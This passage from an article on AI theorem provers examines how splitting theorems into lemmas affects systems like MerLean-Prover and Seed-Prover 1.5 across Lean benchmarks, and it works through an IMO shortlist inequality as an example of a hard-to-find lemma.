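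The same system did worse when a weaker model split the theorems. For Jordan's theorem about derangements, the small model Claude Haiku made a plan with nine statements, while Opus needed three. Haiku took more than four and a half hours and cost $26, compared with 16 minutes and $14 for Opus, even though Haiku's tokens cost much less. On two harder theorems, Haiku failed to finish within 12 hours. More lemmas can be a sign that the planner has missed a shorter proof.

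MerLean-Prover solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems in a total of 789 minutes. Numina-Lean-Agent, which Yao describes as Claude Code with an extended set of Lean tools, also solved all 12 but took 3,889 minutes. So a general agent can match the score of a system that splits theorems if it has more time. These times don't measure computation, since one system may run more model calls in parallel.

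### Training on the lemmas

The comparisons above mostly change what a system does at test time, but training on proved lemmas could have its own effect. To separate the two, researchers would need to train one prover with subgoal data and another without it, then test each with and without splitting. If the prover trained on subgoals proves more theorems than the other even without splitting, the data improved it as a prover, but if it does so only with splitting, it has mainly learned to work with lemmas.

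None of the studies discussed here reports all four runs. Dong and colleagues come closest with their 7-billion-parameter Isabelle model. After reinforcement learning, and with the same number of attempts, the version that could propose lemmas scored higher than the version that couldn't by 3.1 points on the main AFP test, 1.8 points on newer theorems, and 0.4 points on miniF2F. But the model also proposed lemmas during the test, so these gains combine the effects of training with lemmas and using them at test time. The gains are also small compared with the differences between test-time systems, though the model is old and its lemmas were rarely complex.

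*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports that lemma-based proofs helped training get past a plateau, partly by supplying new problems. This result supports the idea behind DeepSeek's curriculum, but new problems from another source might have had the same effect on training.

DeepSeek's own results don't settle how much decomposition helps either, because Ren and colleagues report no prover trained without subgoals. As a simple control, they could train a second prover with the subgoals in the practice set replaced by the same number of other new statements of similar difficulty, keep everything else the same, and compare the two provers on whole theorems.

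Delta Prover and MerLean-Prover split theorems well without specialized training on the results, so such training isn't necessary for good performance today. But their underlying models were trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, possibly including published Lean proofs with lemmas. Google and Anthropic don't publish enough about their training data to rule this out, so these systems don't show that models can learn to split theorems without examples.

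### PutnamBench and the harder benchmarks

PutnamBench has little room left to measure how much decomposition helps. By December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved all but 80 of its problems. The Seed-Prover 1.5 paper reports scores of 75.8% for Aleph Prover, 70.0% for Hilbert and 56.1% for AlphaProof, which searches step by step. In May 2026, Li and colleagues described the benchmark as close to fully solved. Aleph's developer has since claimed a complete score, but this has not been independently established.

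Scores on FATE-X have risen even faster. In December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5's full system solved 33 of the 100 problems, 23 more than its prover alone. In *Maestro*'s tests the following year, the plain agent with Claude Fable 5 solved 77 without any imposed splitting, and the full coordinated system solved 91. The plain agent's lead of 44 problems over Seed-Prover 1.5's full system is almost twice the gain that system had made over its own prover. Newer models seem to have contributed more than any particular way of dividing a proof, although they may also have seen solutions published in the meantime.

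Older measurements of decomposition are hard to apply to current systems. When a prover can write only short proofs, splitting lets it prove theorems it otherwise could not. An agent that can write and correct long proofs has less need for an outside program to split theorems. FormalQualBench leaves more room for comparison, since MerLean-Prover had proved fewer than half of the benchmark's theorems as of May 2026.

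### Missing theory and new definitions

Splitting works best when the lemmas are close to facts already in Mathlib. Seed-Prover 1.5 searches Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H, compared with once or twice on PutnamBench. Graduate-level problems depend more on existing theory, and if a needed theorem is missing, the system has to prove it too. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives limited Mathlib support as one of the main reasons for the system's lower score on harder problems.

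One extreme example in FormalQualBench is the Green–Tao theorem, which states that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. MerLean-Prover didn't prove it. The standard proof uses Szemerédi's theorem, which is itself hard to prove. Stating Szemerédi's theorem as a subgoal is a correct and useful step in a sketch, but if the library has no proof of it, proving that subgoal is a major formalization project. Splitting it again leads to more missing theory before it reaches anything a prover can finish quickly.

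Li and colleagues suspect that this happened on a smaller scale in the trial run of Banach–Stone that grew to 58 statements. They suggest using failed decompositions to find gaps in Mathlib. If many unrelated plans fail on the same kind of lemma, adding lemmas of that kind to the library could help more than improving the planner.

New definitions cause similar trouble. Suppose a combinatorics problem defines a "good" coloring of a grid. Before starting the main argument, the prover may need to show that swapping two colors keeps a coloring good, or that every smaller grid inside a good one is also good. Several subgoals may need these facts, and the system will have to prove them repeatedly unless it shares them between subgoals. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 48% of CombiBench, where problems often introduce new definitions, compared with 88% of PutnamBench. Some of that gap comes from serious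 errors that ByteDance's researchers found in CombiBench's formal statements.

Provers can sometimes prove theorems that involve new definitions. The original Seed-Prover, in its light setting, solved 81.8% of MiniCTX-v2, a benchmark of theorems from recent Lean projects in subjects such as high-energy physics and number theory. The benchmark also supplies the definitions and lemmas around each theorem, so the basic facts a prover needs have often already been proved, whereas a contest problem usually comes with none.

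### When finding the lemma is the hard part

Hilbert and the original Seed-Prover both failed on the same miniF2F problem, A6 from the 2007 IMO shortlist. For Seed-Prover, this includes the heavy setting, with its thousands of conjectures. The problem takes 100 nonnegative numbers whose squares add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

S = a₁²a₂ + a₂²a₃ + … + a₁₀₀²a₁ < 12/25.

A standard solution starts by regrouping three copies of the sum. With the indices wrapping around after 100,

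3S = Σ aₖ₊₁(aₖ² + 2aₖ₊₁aₖ₊₂).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(3S)² ≤ Σ (aₖ² + 2aₖ₊₁aₖ₊₂)²,

because the squares of the aₖ add up to 1. Further estimates show that the right side is at most 2. So S is at most √2/3, or about 0.471, which is just below 12/25 = 0.48.

Once the regrouped sum is known, the proof splits naturally into an identity, one use of Cauchy–Schwarz and a few estimates. Without that sum, a planner can propose many true inequalities that are too weak, or stronger ones that are false, and splitting those inequalities further would not produce it. This may not be why both systems failed, since the indices and sums are also awkward in Lean, but it shows that a prover has to find the right lemmas as well as be good at proving them.

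On PutnamBench, planners also had to find the proofs themselves. Varambally and colleagues cite a study in which human graders found that general-purpose models could solve about 83% of the problems informally. Hilbert proved 70% in Lean. Splitting can help close this gap by turning an informal proof into smaller formal tasks. For the roughly 17% of problems that the models could not solve informally, they first needed a better mathematical idea.
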